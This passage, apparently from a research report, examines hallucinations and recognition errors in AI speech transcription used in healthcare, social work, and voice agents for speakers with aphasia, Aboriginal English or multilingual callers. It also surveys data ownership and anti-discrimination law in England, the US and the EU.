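Neither aphasia study found hallucinations in the other companies' systems, but those results may not hold for newer versions. Google has since replaced the model in the audit twice, and many recognisers now include a large language model. In *Transcribing trust*, Parker (2025) describes the newer models in public-sector transcription tools as far more accurate than earlier ones, but high average accuracy does not rule out hallucinations. In the 2023 tests, transcripts that contained invented text were often otherwise highly accurate.

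### Why readers miss invented text

Readers can often spot garbled text. Someone who sees "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins". Invented text may show no sign of an error, because it follows from the sentence before it. In one recording, a speaker described falling ill with a virus, and Whisper added "but I didn't take any medication, I took Hyperactivated Antibiotics". The drug's name might make a doctor suspicious, but if Whisper had named a real antibiotic, the sentence would look like any other remark about treatment.

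A colleague who was not at the appointment would need the recording to find out that the patient never said this. Whisper's hallucinations were exposed in 2023 by transcribing the same speech again and comparing the results, which also requires the recording. Once a service deletes the audio, neither check is possible.

### Use in hospitals

Mei and colleagues cite a 2024 Associated Press investigation of Whisper by reporters including Hilke Schellmann, who also worked on both aphasia studies. The investigation covered Nabla, a medical transcription tool built on Whisper. More than 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems were using Nabla, and it had transcribed over seven million visits. Many patients could therefore be affected, but the number of errors cannot be calculated from the error rate in short research recordings, because a company that builds on Whisper can add its own checks.

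In England, Healthwatch found that AI scribes had recorded the wrong drugs and diagnoses. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 such products are in use and none is regulated as a medical device. A wrong drug name could be an ordinary recognition error, so these findings do not show how often scribes invent text. Hallucinations can also enter after transcription, when a language model summarises what the patient said, so an accurate transcript does not guarantee an accurate note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) treats summarisation as a separate safety risk.

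### Social workers' records

Council social workers in the UK use similar tools when they assess what care an adult needs or whether a child is safe. The software records the conversation, transcribes it and drafts the official document. According to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 85 local authorities use such tools for social care.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, studied the use of AI transcription tools in social work for its report *Scribe and Prejudice*. It interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Most interviewees said the tools saved them time. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and many could pay more attention to the person they were speaking to because they no longer had to take notes.

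The interviewees also described invented text. One social worker's draft indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had "at no point" mentioned them, according to BASW, the professional association for social workers. CARE writes that false warnings of this kind have appeared in official records, but in this case the social worker noticed the statement and removed it before it reached the council's system.

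Checking does not always work. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, described the findings in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers checked each draft line by line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors. None of them thought their own records still contained AI errors, but some believed they had seen such errors in colleagues' records. Bruff also gave general examples of errors in AI-drafted records, such as wrong names and passages about pets or the weather that crowded out a child's distress at their parents' arguments.

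Nobody knows how often this happens. Bruff said that councils mostly evaluate the tools by the time they save, and that many lack the staff to check the quality of the records as well. The government took a similar approach when it published guidance on AI in social care for England in November 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that a pilot in Swindon cut the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, but gives no error rate. It also counts as a success that the assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30, though a person with aphasia might need the full 90 minutes.

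Dumfries and Galloway, a council with more experience, is enthusiastic about a tool called Magic Notes. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, said in the same webinar that a pilot had saved staff up to nine hours a week on average. About 300 staff now use the tool regularly. They must edit every note, and their managers carry out further checks. Morgan described the tool as "a Dictaphone and a typist" and considers its records more detailed and accurate than before, but he gave no measurements of accuracy. His comparison also leaves out the main risk, which is that the tool may invent words where a typist who could not hear would normally leave a gap.

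Public support depends on this checking. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) studied attitudes to the tools in social care. In the experiment that Jed Meers described at the webinar, carers in England read about an assessment in which a social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. They rated the version that mentioned no check much lower on almost every question. The checked version did better than handwritten notes on transparency and on providing enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on treating the client as a person.

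None of this evidence is specifically about aphasia. The institute's interviews did not measure errors, and Bruff relied on other research to suggest that the tools may work less well for people with accents or speech impediments. The invented text could have come from either the recogniser or the language model that wrote the summary. The interviews show that invented text reaches social workers' drafts, and the aphasia studies give reason to expect more of it when a client pauses for a long time.

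### When the recording no longer exists

Some of these tools delete the audio within 30 days by default. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE calls this "potentially a fatal flaw" in the safeguards (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*). She also argues that companies have accepted the risk of hallucination as a design choice, because using a language model to fill gaps in poor audio makes the text more plausible but also more likely to contain invented text.

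Family courts already receive such text. In an April lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), the speaker said that court documents frequently contain AI-generated content, partly because social workers use transcription tools. A council might ask a court to take a child into care, relying on a record that the mother spoke of suicide. If she denies it, the court has only her word against the document and the social worker's memory. Lefley points out that a parent who did say something damaging could also blame the software, knowing that no recording exists.

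There are reasons to delete recordings, since they contain intimate details about families and cost money to store. JUSTICE accepts that data protection and storage limit what councils can keep, and wants judges, social workers, regulators and families to help set the standard. In criminal cases, the police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI to transcribe it.

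Deleting the audio puts a client with aphasia at a particular disadvantage. Most people can at least read a draft and explain what is wrong with it. Someone who struggles to find words may be unable to do that in time, or to convince anyone that they didn't say a fluent sentence attributed to them in the record.

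## Aboriginal English in Australia and multilingual callers in South Africa

A client who disputes an AI-written record needs the recording, but whoever holds it can also copy it, sell it or train other software on it. Speakers of Aboriginal English in Australia face this problem because Google wants recordings of their speech to improve its recognisers. In South Africa, companies are introducing voice agents that may handle only one or two of the languages their callers speak. The evidence in both countries comes mostly from interviews and companies' claims rather than measured error rates.

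### Sounds, words and silences

Aboriginal English grew out of forced contact between Indigenous people and British colonists. Australia had more than 400 Indigenous languages before colonisation. Governments took Aboriginal children from their families and made pupils speak English, and most of those languages are now extinct or critically endangered. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak Aboriginal English. The variety ranges from forms close to standard Australian English to forms that most speakers of the standard cannot understand.

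The table gives some of its features, with examples from the paper. The errors in the last column are illustrations, not recorded cases.

| Feature | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds in a different order | "aks" for "ask" | The recogniser writes "axe" |
| Double negative | "never done nothing" | The software takes it to mean "did something" |
| Double subject | "My niece, she did it" | The software treats the niece and "she" as two people |
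| Word from an Indigenous language | "dardy" (good, or good-looking) | The recogniser writes a similar English word |
| Tag at the end of a sentence | "unna" | The recogniser drops the tag and a question becomes a statement |

Some conversational habits could cause trouble even if the recogniser got every word right. Many Indigenous people find direct questions awkward or offensive, yet voice agents rely on them. Indigenous people have also been known to answer "yes" to non-Indigenous people without fully understanding the question, which linguists call "gratuitous concurrence". If callers do the same with voice agents, reading a request back to them is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A caller who wanted to move Tuesday's appointment might say "yes" when asked, "You want to cancel Tuesday's appointment, is that right?"

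Rodriguez Louro (2026) writes in *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias* that in places such as Wadeye, in the Northern Territory, a long silence is part of what a speaker is communicating. Transcription systems usually mark such silences as hesitation or cut them out.

### Speaking "white" at home

*'We gotta act white'* (Rodriguez Louro, 2025) describes Indigenous-led interviews that show how these failures affect daily life. Amy, 25, asked a device to ring one of her sisters, and it rang a former boss. Tina, 49, could not get a device to play "Bindi Bindi", a song by an Aboriginal artist. The title means "butterfly" in Nyungar, a language of south-west Australia.

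Most adult speakers of Aboriginal English already switch to standard English at work or at the doctor's. The interviewees now had to put on a "professional white voice" at home too, for example to phone a friend while cooking. Some blamed themselves, and one wondered whether the cause was "a low IQ". The article shows that some speakers report the same strain and self-blame as people in the US studies, but it does not show how common this is, because it does not give the number of interviewees.

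### Uses in health and public services

Hutchinson and colleagues foresee four main uses for a recogniser that handles Aboriginal English: dictation, transcripts of personal messages such as voicemail, video captions, and spoken dialogue with machines. Spoken dialogue includes call centres for banks and government services, where they expect fewer callers to give up. They also suggest machine translation of health and social services material into Aboriginal English, citing evidence that health campaigns in the variety benefit communities.

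How speech should be transcribed depends on who will use the transcript. Converting "aks" to "ask" does no harm if software only uses the transcript to identify what a caller wants. But when a person will read it, standardising words can remove something the speaker meant to express, as when "Blak", a spelling some Indigenous people choose deliberately, becomes "Black". The researchers' guidelines therefore keep borrowed words and add an English translation, so that a nurse who has never heard "dardy" can read both what the patient said and what it meant.

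Errors can also damage a speaker's credibility. Rodriguez Louro cites an experiment by researchers at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon in which people watched a presentation with either accurate or error-filled subtitles. Those who saw the errors rated the speaker as less clear and less knowledgeable. An official reading a garbled transcript of a benefits claimant's account might misjudge the claimant in the same way, and would have no video to correct that impression.

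Neither the paper nor Google's announcement of the project gives an error rate for Aboriginal English. The announcement, *A partnership with The University of Western Australia to improve speech technology* (Hutchinson, 2025), reports only "serious misalignment" between speech and captions on YouTube. The team had collected 776 videos, totalling 111 hours, to help write its transcription guidelines.

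Word error rate would also be hard to interpret, because Aboriginal English has no standard spelling. "Gadigal" and "Cadigal" are both accepted names for the people of the Sydney region, but a recogniser that writes one when the reference transcript has the other gets an error. Counting wrong letters instead of wrong words would reduce that penalty, but it would equally reduce the penalty for confusing "Kukatja" with "Kukatj", two unrelated languages from places thousands of kilometres apart. The team plans to compile a list of accepted spellings and ask Aboriginal people which errors matter to them.

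### Recording speech without taking stories

Google funds the project, and the University of Western Australia leads the collection of recordings. Two of the university's researchers, Celeste Rodríguez Louro and the Nyungar scholar Glenys Collard, had already recorded Aboriginal English through "yarning", an Indigenous form of storytelling and conversation. Participants spoke freely, including about dispossession, trauma and suicide, and those recordings remain closed to outsiders.

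The researchers decided that yarning without set topics would be unsafe because a technology company would use the recordings. An Indigenous-owned consultancy instead designed pictures to prompt talk about everyday subjects such as fishing or going to the shops. Participants are paid and can record at home. Indigenous research assistants check the results and delete culturally unsafe material, such as stories about specific people and places. An Indigenous committee advises on the whole process.

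These precautions probably make the recordings less useful for health services. A recogniser trained on talk about fishing may do poorly when someone rings about chest pain or a death in the family. Deleting stories about people and places also removes some of the names that recognisers tend to get wrong. A health service might need a separate set of recordings with stricter limits on its use.

Google was due to add Aboriginal English to its services in mid-2026. When the project launched, SBS's *Google and language researchers team up to teach AI Aboriginal English* warned that cultural sensitivities and a lack of reference materials could delay the addition.

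### Imported voice agents in South Africa

iAfrica reported in June 2026 that most of the voice agents South African businesses are introducing come from the United States, sound American and process calls on servers abroad. *Lost in translation* (Mazodze, 2026) reports that researchers and local suppliers warn of problems with accent, delay and language. Many of the specific complaints come from companies that sell alternatives, and they concern business phone lines rather than clinics or benefits agencies.

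Untapped AI, a Cape Town company that sells voice agents, says callers are much more likely to hang up on a robotic or foreign-sounding voice. It bases this on data from its own call centre, but iAfrica's report gives no figures. The claim is about how the agents sound, not how well they understand callers. Untapped AI recorded 20 South Africans in a studio to give its agents local voices, which would not in itself make the agents better at recognising local speech.

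In *SA's AI voice automation breakthrough* (2026), a February press release on ITWeb, Untapped AI said it had overcome the two barriers it sees facing global products, accent and delay. But its agents work only in English and Afrikaans, with isiZulu and isiXhosa in development. When a caller switches to an African language, the agent asks them to return to English or Afrikaans. A local voice might encourage callers to switch, because it suggests the agent will understand them.

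The argument about slow connections comes mainly from Bruce von Maltitz, chief executive of 1Stream, which sells telephone systems and voice bots to call centres. In *The 400ms benchmark*, von Maltitz (2026) argues that a reply after about 400 milliseconds feels natural, while one that takes more than 700 sounds like a machine that can't keep up. Routing calls through overseas servers adds to the delay. 1Stream says its systems typically reply within 300 to 700 milliseconds.

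If an agent replies slowly, a caller who thinks it has not heard may start again and talk over its reply. But to reply within 400 milliseconds, an agent has to decide even sooner that the caller has finished. A target that suits fluent callers could therefore lead it to interrupt people who pause for longer because of aphasia or because silence is part of how they communicate.

Callers also change languages mid-sentence, and connections vary during a call. Demonstrations rarely include either, as von Maltitz (2026) points out in *AI voice is no longer the question. Choosing the right provider is*. The article's advice serves 1Stream's interests, but a public service could easily follow it by testing a voice agent on mixed-language calls over a poor mobile connection before buying it.

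### Languages with many speakers and little data

Jan Buys, a computer scientist at the University of Cape Town, is the most independent of these critics, although his team has also built a language model. According to African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026), developers class isiZulu as "low-resource" because it has far less written training material than English, even though more than 12 million South Africans speak it. The same is true of nine of South Africa's 11 official written languages. Buys told iAfrica that some large models have limited support for isiZulu, while other systems translate the caller's words into English first. He could not say which approach businesses use.

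He advises buyers to ask suppliers what "language support" means and how to verify it. For isiZulu and isiXhosa, *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* suggests counting errors on click consonants separately, because a missing click can change a word's meaning. The paper also notes that language models tend to assign low probability to sentences that mix two languages. It offers a framework for audits but reports no tests of its own.

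The supplier Euphoria Telecom told iAfrica that transcription tools often mistake Afrikaans for Dutch and perform poorly when speakers switch to isiZulu or isiXhosa. Lelapa AI advertises live transcription of mixed isiZulu and English on its *Vulavula Live* page and is introducing it with selected business customers. If the product works as advertised, iAfrica's report is too pessimistic in saying that accent and delay are solvable but language is not.

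Asking isiZulu speakers to continue in English may delay bilingual callers by only a few seconds, but it could shut out an older person who speaks little English. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies* treats such a response as a language policy, even if the company considers it a technical default. On a benefits line, being shut out could be an allocative harm.

### The risks of being recognised well

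Better recognition would help many of these callers, but some may not want it everywhere. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that some speakers of Aboriginal English might prefer to use standard English with machines if it gets things done faster, and that there has been little research on their preferences. A person might want a phone to understand "home talk" in messages to relatives but prefer not to use it with a bank.

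Accurate transcripts also make surveillance easier. The paper lists being able to search recordings by word as a benefit, but a welfare agency could use this to search years of calls for remarks about who lives with a claimant. Surveillance is not among the nine risks the researchers identify. Poor recognition offers some accidental privacy, but this protection is unreliable because a misrecognised remark could also put someone under suspicion.

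Software that supports several varieties often has to identify which one a caller is speaking. Hutchinson and colleagues want a standard code for Aboriginal English, chosen with the community, so that systems can handle it properly. An organisation could also infer from that code that a caller is probably Aboriginal when the caller has not said so. It could use the code to select a better recogniser or to treat the caller differently.

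Developers can also use recordings to train software that imitates people. Buys warns that fraudsters could use authentic-sounding South African voices to deceive older people who would be suspicious of a foreign voice. Von Maltitz considers it a sign of quality that many callers cannot tell 1Stream's bots from people. Hutchinson and colleagues urge caution about assistants that "sound Indigenous", because these could reproduce a history of racial servitude when they serve non-Indigenous customers. A company could use the same recordings to train both speech recognition and synthetic voices unless its licence forbids it.

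### Who controls the recordings

The University of Western Australia owns the Aboriginal English recordings and controls their licensing. Google gets a licence to use them commercially and will own any recognisers it builds from them. This protects speakers more than if Google owned the recordings too, but the community does not own them either, and the Indigenous committee's role is advisory. Google also chose the project's goal, and the researchers acknowledge that this prevented Indigenous people from having full control.

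The research agreement has a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, but it commits the two parties only to agree "the extent to which" Australian protocols should apply. The researchers expect to make the recordings openly available, subject to the committee's advice. That would let Indigenous developers build their own tools without asking Google. It would also make misuse much harder to prevent, because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

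South African suppliers describe control differently. Untapped AI says it protects data by running its own systems and routing calls through South African data centres. This may keep recordings out of foreign hands, but the company still makes the decisions about them, not the callers. Buys wants South Africa to develop its own AI so that it does not depend on large American companies. His team's MzansiLM, a small text model trained on all 11 official written languages, is free for researchers and developers to use. It does not transcribe speech, and Buys accepts that larger models will outperform it in most practical uses.

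Most people in Liang and Wassink's US survey were willing to provide recordings, but Liang and Wassink also cite research that stresses fair pay and a share in decisions. The case for taking part is strongest when people have to use a service anyway, such as a benefits line, and the recordings will be used only to improve how well it recognises their speech. A community could reasonably agree to that while refusing to let anyone use the same recordings to imitate its voices or identify its members. To enforce those limits, it would need the power to withhold the recordings, which an advisory committee does not have.

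## What the law requires when a public service cannot understand a caller

In England and the United States, a public service must usually find another way to serve a caller whose disability prevents its voice agent from understanding them. Its duty to a caller with a strong accent is seldom as clear. The European Union's AI Act regulates the systems themselves, but probably places few duties on an ordinary booking line.

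Two invented callers show how the rules differ. Anne had a stroke two years ago and speaks in short, slurred phrases. Joseph speaks the service's language fluently but has a strong accent. Each rings a surgery and a benefits agency, where the voice agents fail to recognise what they say.

### England: a caller with a speech disability

Anne's strongest protection is the Equality Act 2010. If the way a service works puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, the provider must take reasonable steps, at its own expense, to avoid that disadvantage. "Substantial" means only more than minor or trivial. The Act defines disability as an impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on everyday activities, where "long-term" normally means at least a year. Anne would almost certainly count as disabled under this definition, but someone hoarse from a cold would not.

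The duty is anticipatory, as NHS England's *About the standard* explains, so providers must plan for disabled people's needs before anyone complains. It applies to the benefits agency as well as the surgery. Adding Anne's number to the list of callers who go straight to staff would cost very little, so the surgery would struggle to justify refusing. A list that patients have never heard of may not be enough, because the surgery must also anticipate the needs of disabled callers it has not yet identified. If the surgery fails to make a reasonable adjustment, Anne can sue in the county court, normally within six months, and the court can award damages for injured feelings.

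The NHS also has a more detailed rule, the Accessible Information Standard, which requires health and adult social care services to identify, record, flag, share, meet and review the communication needs of disabled people. NHS England's implementation guidance, *Accessible Information Standard*, includes people with aphasia. Each patient must have at least one usable way to contact the service, such as email or text message. According to the guidance, relying on one method for everyone is unlikely to comply. Staff should record a formal incident whenever a service does not meet someone's needs. If staff noticed Anne's failed call, it would then appear in the surgery's records as a failure.

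Services need only "have regard" to the standard. NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards* explains that this allows them to depart from a standard if they can justify doing so. The Next Web therefore overstated the standard's legal force when it wrote, in its report on the stroke survivor who changed surgery, that it "obliges" surgeries to meet patients' needs. The surgery's firmer obligation came from the Equality Act.

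Parliament has since strengthened the law on such standards. Organisations now "must comply" with them under *Health and adult social care services*, the relevant part of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The change took effect in summer 2025, shortly after NHS England published its revised standard on 30 June, so it does not cover that standard. Older standards keep the weaker duty until the NHS republishes them, as the diagnostics trade body BIVDA explained in *NHS* (2025). The health minister Zubir Ahmed (2025) said in *Health Services*, a written answer to Parliament, that there was no timeline for a mandatory version.

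Supervision is also weak. Another minister, Preet Kaur Gill (2026), said in *Health Services* that the bodies that commission care are responsible for monitoring compliance. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services, takes the standard into account but does not check that services meet it. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *The updated Accessible Information Standard is now available* (2025) reports that only 35% of the 139 NHS trusts that answered a request from the patient watchdog Healthwatch said they complied fully. Trusts mostly run hospitals, so the figure may not describe GP surgeries. Services should complete their first self-assessments under the revised standard by March 2027.

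At present, Anne's complaint is against the surgery, but a future standard could apply to the companies that make voice agents. According to HCR Law's *Healthtech regulation don't sit on your hands*, an amended law has, since 5 February 2026, let the government and NHS England set standards for a wider range of organisations, now including IT suppliers.

### England: a caller with a strong accent

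The Accessible Information Standard does not help Joseph, because it covers only needs that arise from a disability, impairment or sensory loss. The guidance mentions accents only to note that a disabled patient may find a familiar member of staff easier to understand.

Accent is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act either, but race is, and the Act defines race to include colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. If Joseph's accent is Nigerian, he could claim indirect discrimination. He would have to show that the voice agent puts people of his national or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The surgery could defend itself by showing that using the system was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Answering every call promptly is a legitimate aim, but refusing to transfer callers who cannot use the system would be harder to defend.

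The courts have given some support to the link between accent and origin. In *Carozzi v University of Hertfordshire* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that comments about a worker's accent can amount to harassment related to race. But Joseph's case would be about failing software rather than people's remarks. He would need evidence of how the software performs for others who share his origin, which few services collect.

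A caller from Barnsley has almost no claim, because discrimination law does not treat being from Yorkshire as a national or ethnic origin. A Scottish caller to an English surgery could at least argue for one, because courts have accepted that Scottish and English people have separate national origins.

The public sector equality duty, also in the Equality Act, applies earlier, when a public body decides whether to buy or keep a system. The body must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty governs how the body makes decisions and does not guarantee a result. It covers government departments and NHS bodies. It also covers private organisations when they carry out public functions, which probably includes surgeries treating NHS patients.

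In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. By the same reasoning, an agency that relies on a supplier's assurance that its voice agent understands "a wide range of accents" has probably not done enough. The duty would require the agency to consider disabled callers and ethnic minorities, but it does not cover regional accents, such as Yorkshire, in themselves.

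### United States: disability

Two federal laws protect Anne. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bans disability discrimination by federal agencies and organisations that receive federal money, so it applies to both the Social Security Administration (SSA) and a clinic that takes Medicaid patients. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes on grounds that include disability, race and national origin. Its detailed rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), was in force in July 2026. The rule applies to programmes that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the department's own programmes and the insurance marketplaces set up under the Act, but not to SSA, which is a separate agency.

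The section 1557 rule requires the clinic to communicate with Anne as effectively as it does with other patients and to provide any aids she needs free of charge. The clinic must also change its procedures where necessary to avoid discrimination, unless the change would fundamentally alter the programme. Services delivered through communications technology must be accessible unless this would impose an undue burden. The clinic would find it hard to argue that giving callers a direct route to a receptionist is either an undue burden or a fundamental change.

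The rule also adopts Justice Department regulations that require automated telephone systems to work in real time for people who use communication aids or relay services. In one such service, speech-to-speech relay, a trained operator listens to a caller whose speech is hard to understand and repeats the words. The recogniser might transcribe the operator's voice accurately, but the operator has to wait for Anne to speak. A voice agent that treated the wait as the end of her answer, or hung up, would probably break the rule.

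SSA's section 504 regulations require it to take appropriate steps to communicate effectively with disabled people. The man in the Seattle region who needed a benefits specialist because the chatbot could not understand him therefore had a plausible complaint, though one second-hand account is not enough to establish a violation. In *American Council of the Blind v. Astrue* (2009), a federal court in California enforced section 504 against SSA, ordering it to offer blind people its notices in Braille or as computer files.

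Damages are harder to obtain. The Supreme Court ruled in *Lane v. Peña* (1996) that people cannot win damages from federal agencies for this kind of section 504 violation. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), it ruled that people suing under section 504 or section 1557 cannot recover damages for emotional distress from organisations that receive federal money. If Anne hung up in tears and booked an appointment the next day, an English court could compensate her for the distress, but a US court could not do so under either section.

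### United States: accent and language

The section 1557 rule defines national origin to include a person's "linguistic characteristics" of a national origin group. This wording covers a Nigerian or Mexican accent but not an Appalachian one. A speaker of African American English would more naturally complain of race discrimination, and would have to link the treatment of the dialect to race.

The greater obstacle is that a recogniser's errors are rarely intentional. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans race and national-origin discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, but the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. Courts have generally applied the same limit to race and national-origin claims under section 1557. Federal agencies have traditionally been able to act against practices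 that have unequal effects, even without discriminatory intent, but an executive order of April 2025 directed them to give such cases low priority. Even if Joseph showed that a voice agent had failed him ten times, he might have no practical way to enforce the law.

His position at SSA is even weaker, because Title VI does not apply to programmes that federal agencies run themselves, and the constitutional ban on discrimination requires proof of intent.

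Language access rules do not cover Joseph, because they protect people with limited English and he is fluent. If he spoke mainly Spanish, the clinic would have to take reasonable steps to give him meaningful access, and offer a qualified human interpreter when he needed interpretation. A qualified human translator would also have to review any machine translation of a text critical to his rights or care. The clinic could not simply rely on a voice agent that took his request in Spanish and sent the doctor an unchecked English version, as Emma's language function appears to do.

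In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States by executive order. The order also revoked an instruction from 2000 that told federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or a regulation, so the clinic's duties under section 1557 remained. The change matters more at SSA, whose duty to plan for such callers rested largely on the revoked instruction. The new order lets agency heads decide whether to keep offering services in other languages.

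### The rule on clinical decision tools

The section 1557 rule also covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything a health provider uses to support clinical decisions. This might include a voice agent that assesses symptoms and tells callers to go to hospital, but would not include one that only books appointments.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits providers from discriminating through these tools. Since 1 May 2025, it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables measuring race, national origin, disability or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

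This second duty is poorly suited to speech recognition. If a formula adjusts a kidney test for race, a hospital can easily find the race variable. A speech recogniser takes in only sound, and it can make twice as many errors with one group without using any variable that records group membership. A hospital could search its tools as the rule requires and miss the recogniser, although the general ban would still apply.

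### European Union: which voice systems are high-risk

The AI Act imposes its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, and systems that classify emergency calls or prioritise emergency patients. The European Commission explains how it interprets these categories in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The table applies examples from the accompanying web page, *Essential Services*, to voice systems.

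| Voice system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes emergency calls and listens for signs of danger to help staff classify them | Yes | It helps to rank calls by severity |
| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | No | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
| Schedules medical appointments | Not under the emergency category | It does not deal with life-threatening emergencies |
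| Transcribes and summarises a benefits interview | Exempt on conditions | The official is present, can check the summary and makes the decision |

The second example expressly includes callers who are panicked or unable to communicate, and Anne could be one of them. If the recogniser turned "can't breathe" into "can breathe", the call-taker might send help too late. The system would still not count as high-risk, because it does not itself evaluate or classify the call. The draft treats transcription as a minor aid, but the evidence on dropped negations suggests that a transcript can determine what the decision-maker believes.

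The exemption for benefits interviews has a similar weakness. It depends on an official being able to check the summary, but some social workers spend only two minutes checking drafts from comparable tools.

The Commission counts systems that prioritise applications for benefits or allocate home-care hours as high-risk, because they affect who gets a service and when. A booking line might also be high-risk if its voice agent decided which patients got the day's last appointments. It probably would not be if the agent only passed requests to a receptionist, as Emma does.

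Whether a system is classified as high-risk matters because the duties that follow would produce much of the evidence that buyers now lack. Developers of high-risk systems must test them on data that represents the people who will use them, look for bias, and state how accurate the systems are and, where appropriate, how well they perform for particular groups. These duties do not apply to an ordinary booking line, though it must normally make clear to callers that they are talking to a machine.

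None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start date for systems classified by their use, such as emergency call sorting, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by their own safety laws, including some medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The guidelines may also change. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). Even the final version will not bind the courts.

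### European Union: the two callers

The AI Act gives neither Anne nor Joseph a right to be understood, so they would have to rely on discrimination law. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 bans direct and indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in healthcare and social security. Joseph could use it if his accent marked him as a member of an ethnic group, which a regional accent would not normally do. The EU's Court of Justice has held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin (*Jyske Finans*, 2017).

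No equivalent directive protects disabled people in healthcare and social security, because the EU's general disability directive covers only employment. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to services such as banking and online shopping, but it does not generally cover a surgery's telephone line. Anne would depend mainly on her own country's law. The EU and all its member states have joined the UN disability convention, which requires reasonable accommodation, but how easily she could enforce that requirement would vary by country.

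### Complaints and court cases

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a prominent complaint about speech recognition with federal and Colorado regulators, on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought promotion at the software company Intuit. She had to take an automated video interview made by HireVue and was refused the human captioning she had requested. The ACLU alleged that such software works worse for deaf people and for speakers of non-standard English. HireVue said the complaint had no merit and that Intuit had not used its AI assessment.

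Patients have also sued over speech recognition, but on privacy grounds. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that it had used an AI scribe to record consultations without proper consent and that notes falsely stated that patients had agreed. Neither dispute concerns a health or benefits service that failed to understand a caller, so neither will settle how the law applies to Anne or Joseph.

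Callers in England can get some of the evidence for such a case themselves. Data protection law lets them ask for a recording of their own call, if the service still has it. A few failed calls might be enough to show that Anne needed an adjustment. Joseph would also need to know how the system treats other people. He could make a freedom of information request to find out whether the public body ever tested this, and if it replied that it had not, that would suggest a breach of the equality duty.

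## Attempts to reduce the errors and their effects

The best-supported remedy is fine-tuning, which gives an existing recogniser extra training on a particular kind of speech. It has more than halved errors for some people with speech disabilities or second-language accents. But when Google tried it on African American English, it removed only about one error in thirteen. Organisations can also limit the harm from the remaining errors by testing a voice agent before they buy it and changing how it checks callers' answers, but there is much less evidence on these measures.

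### Collecting African American English

Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, worked with Google to collect about 600 hours of African American English. According to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025), more than 530 people from 32 states took part, contributing a little over an hour of speech each on average. They spent three weeks answering questions such as "What are your hobbies?" and received up to $599. A Black-owned company transcribed the recordings.

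Courtney Heldreth of Google explains in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (2023) that recordings from Google's own products contain little natural African American English, because Black users have learned to avoid it when they talk to machines. Developers therefore lack the recordings they need to build systems that these users could speak to without code-switching. Howard University says its team recruited participants at community events, where people could ask what would happen to their data.

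Howard University owns the recordings and decides who may use them. Google funded the project and has a commercial licence. Researchers at historically Black colleges and universities can apply for access, and Howard will consider other applicants later. The team wrote guidelines for institutions that use the recordings, according to Howard's *A Tool for All*.

Other collections are more open. Speakers in *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023) agreed to the public release of their recordings and received £10 for every 15 minutes of conversation. Howard's terms give a Black institution more control, but a surgery whose supplier is not Google may not benefit for some time. The announcements include no error rates for a recogniser trained on the new recordings.

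Researchers have paid little attention to who controls recordings. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers and found that technical work on fairness was growing, but that few researchers had examined how communities could govern the technology.

### How fine-tuning works

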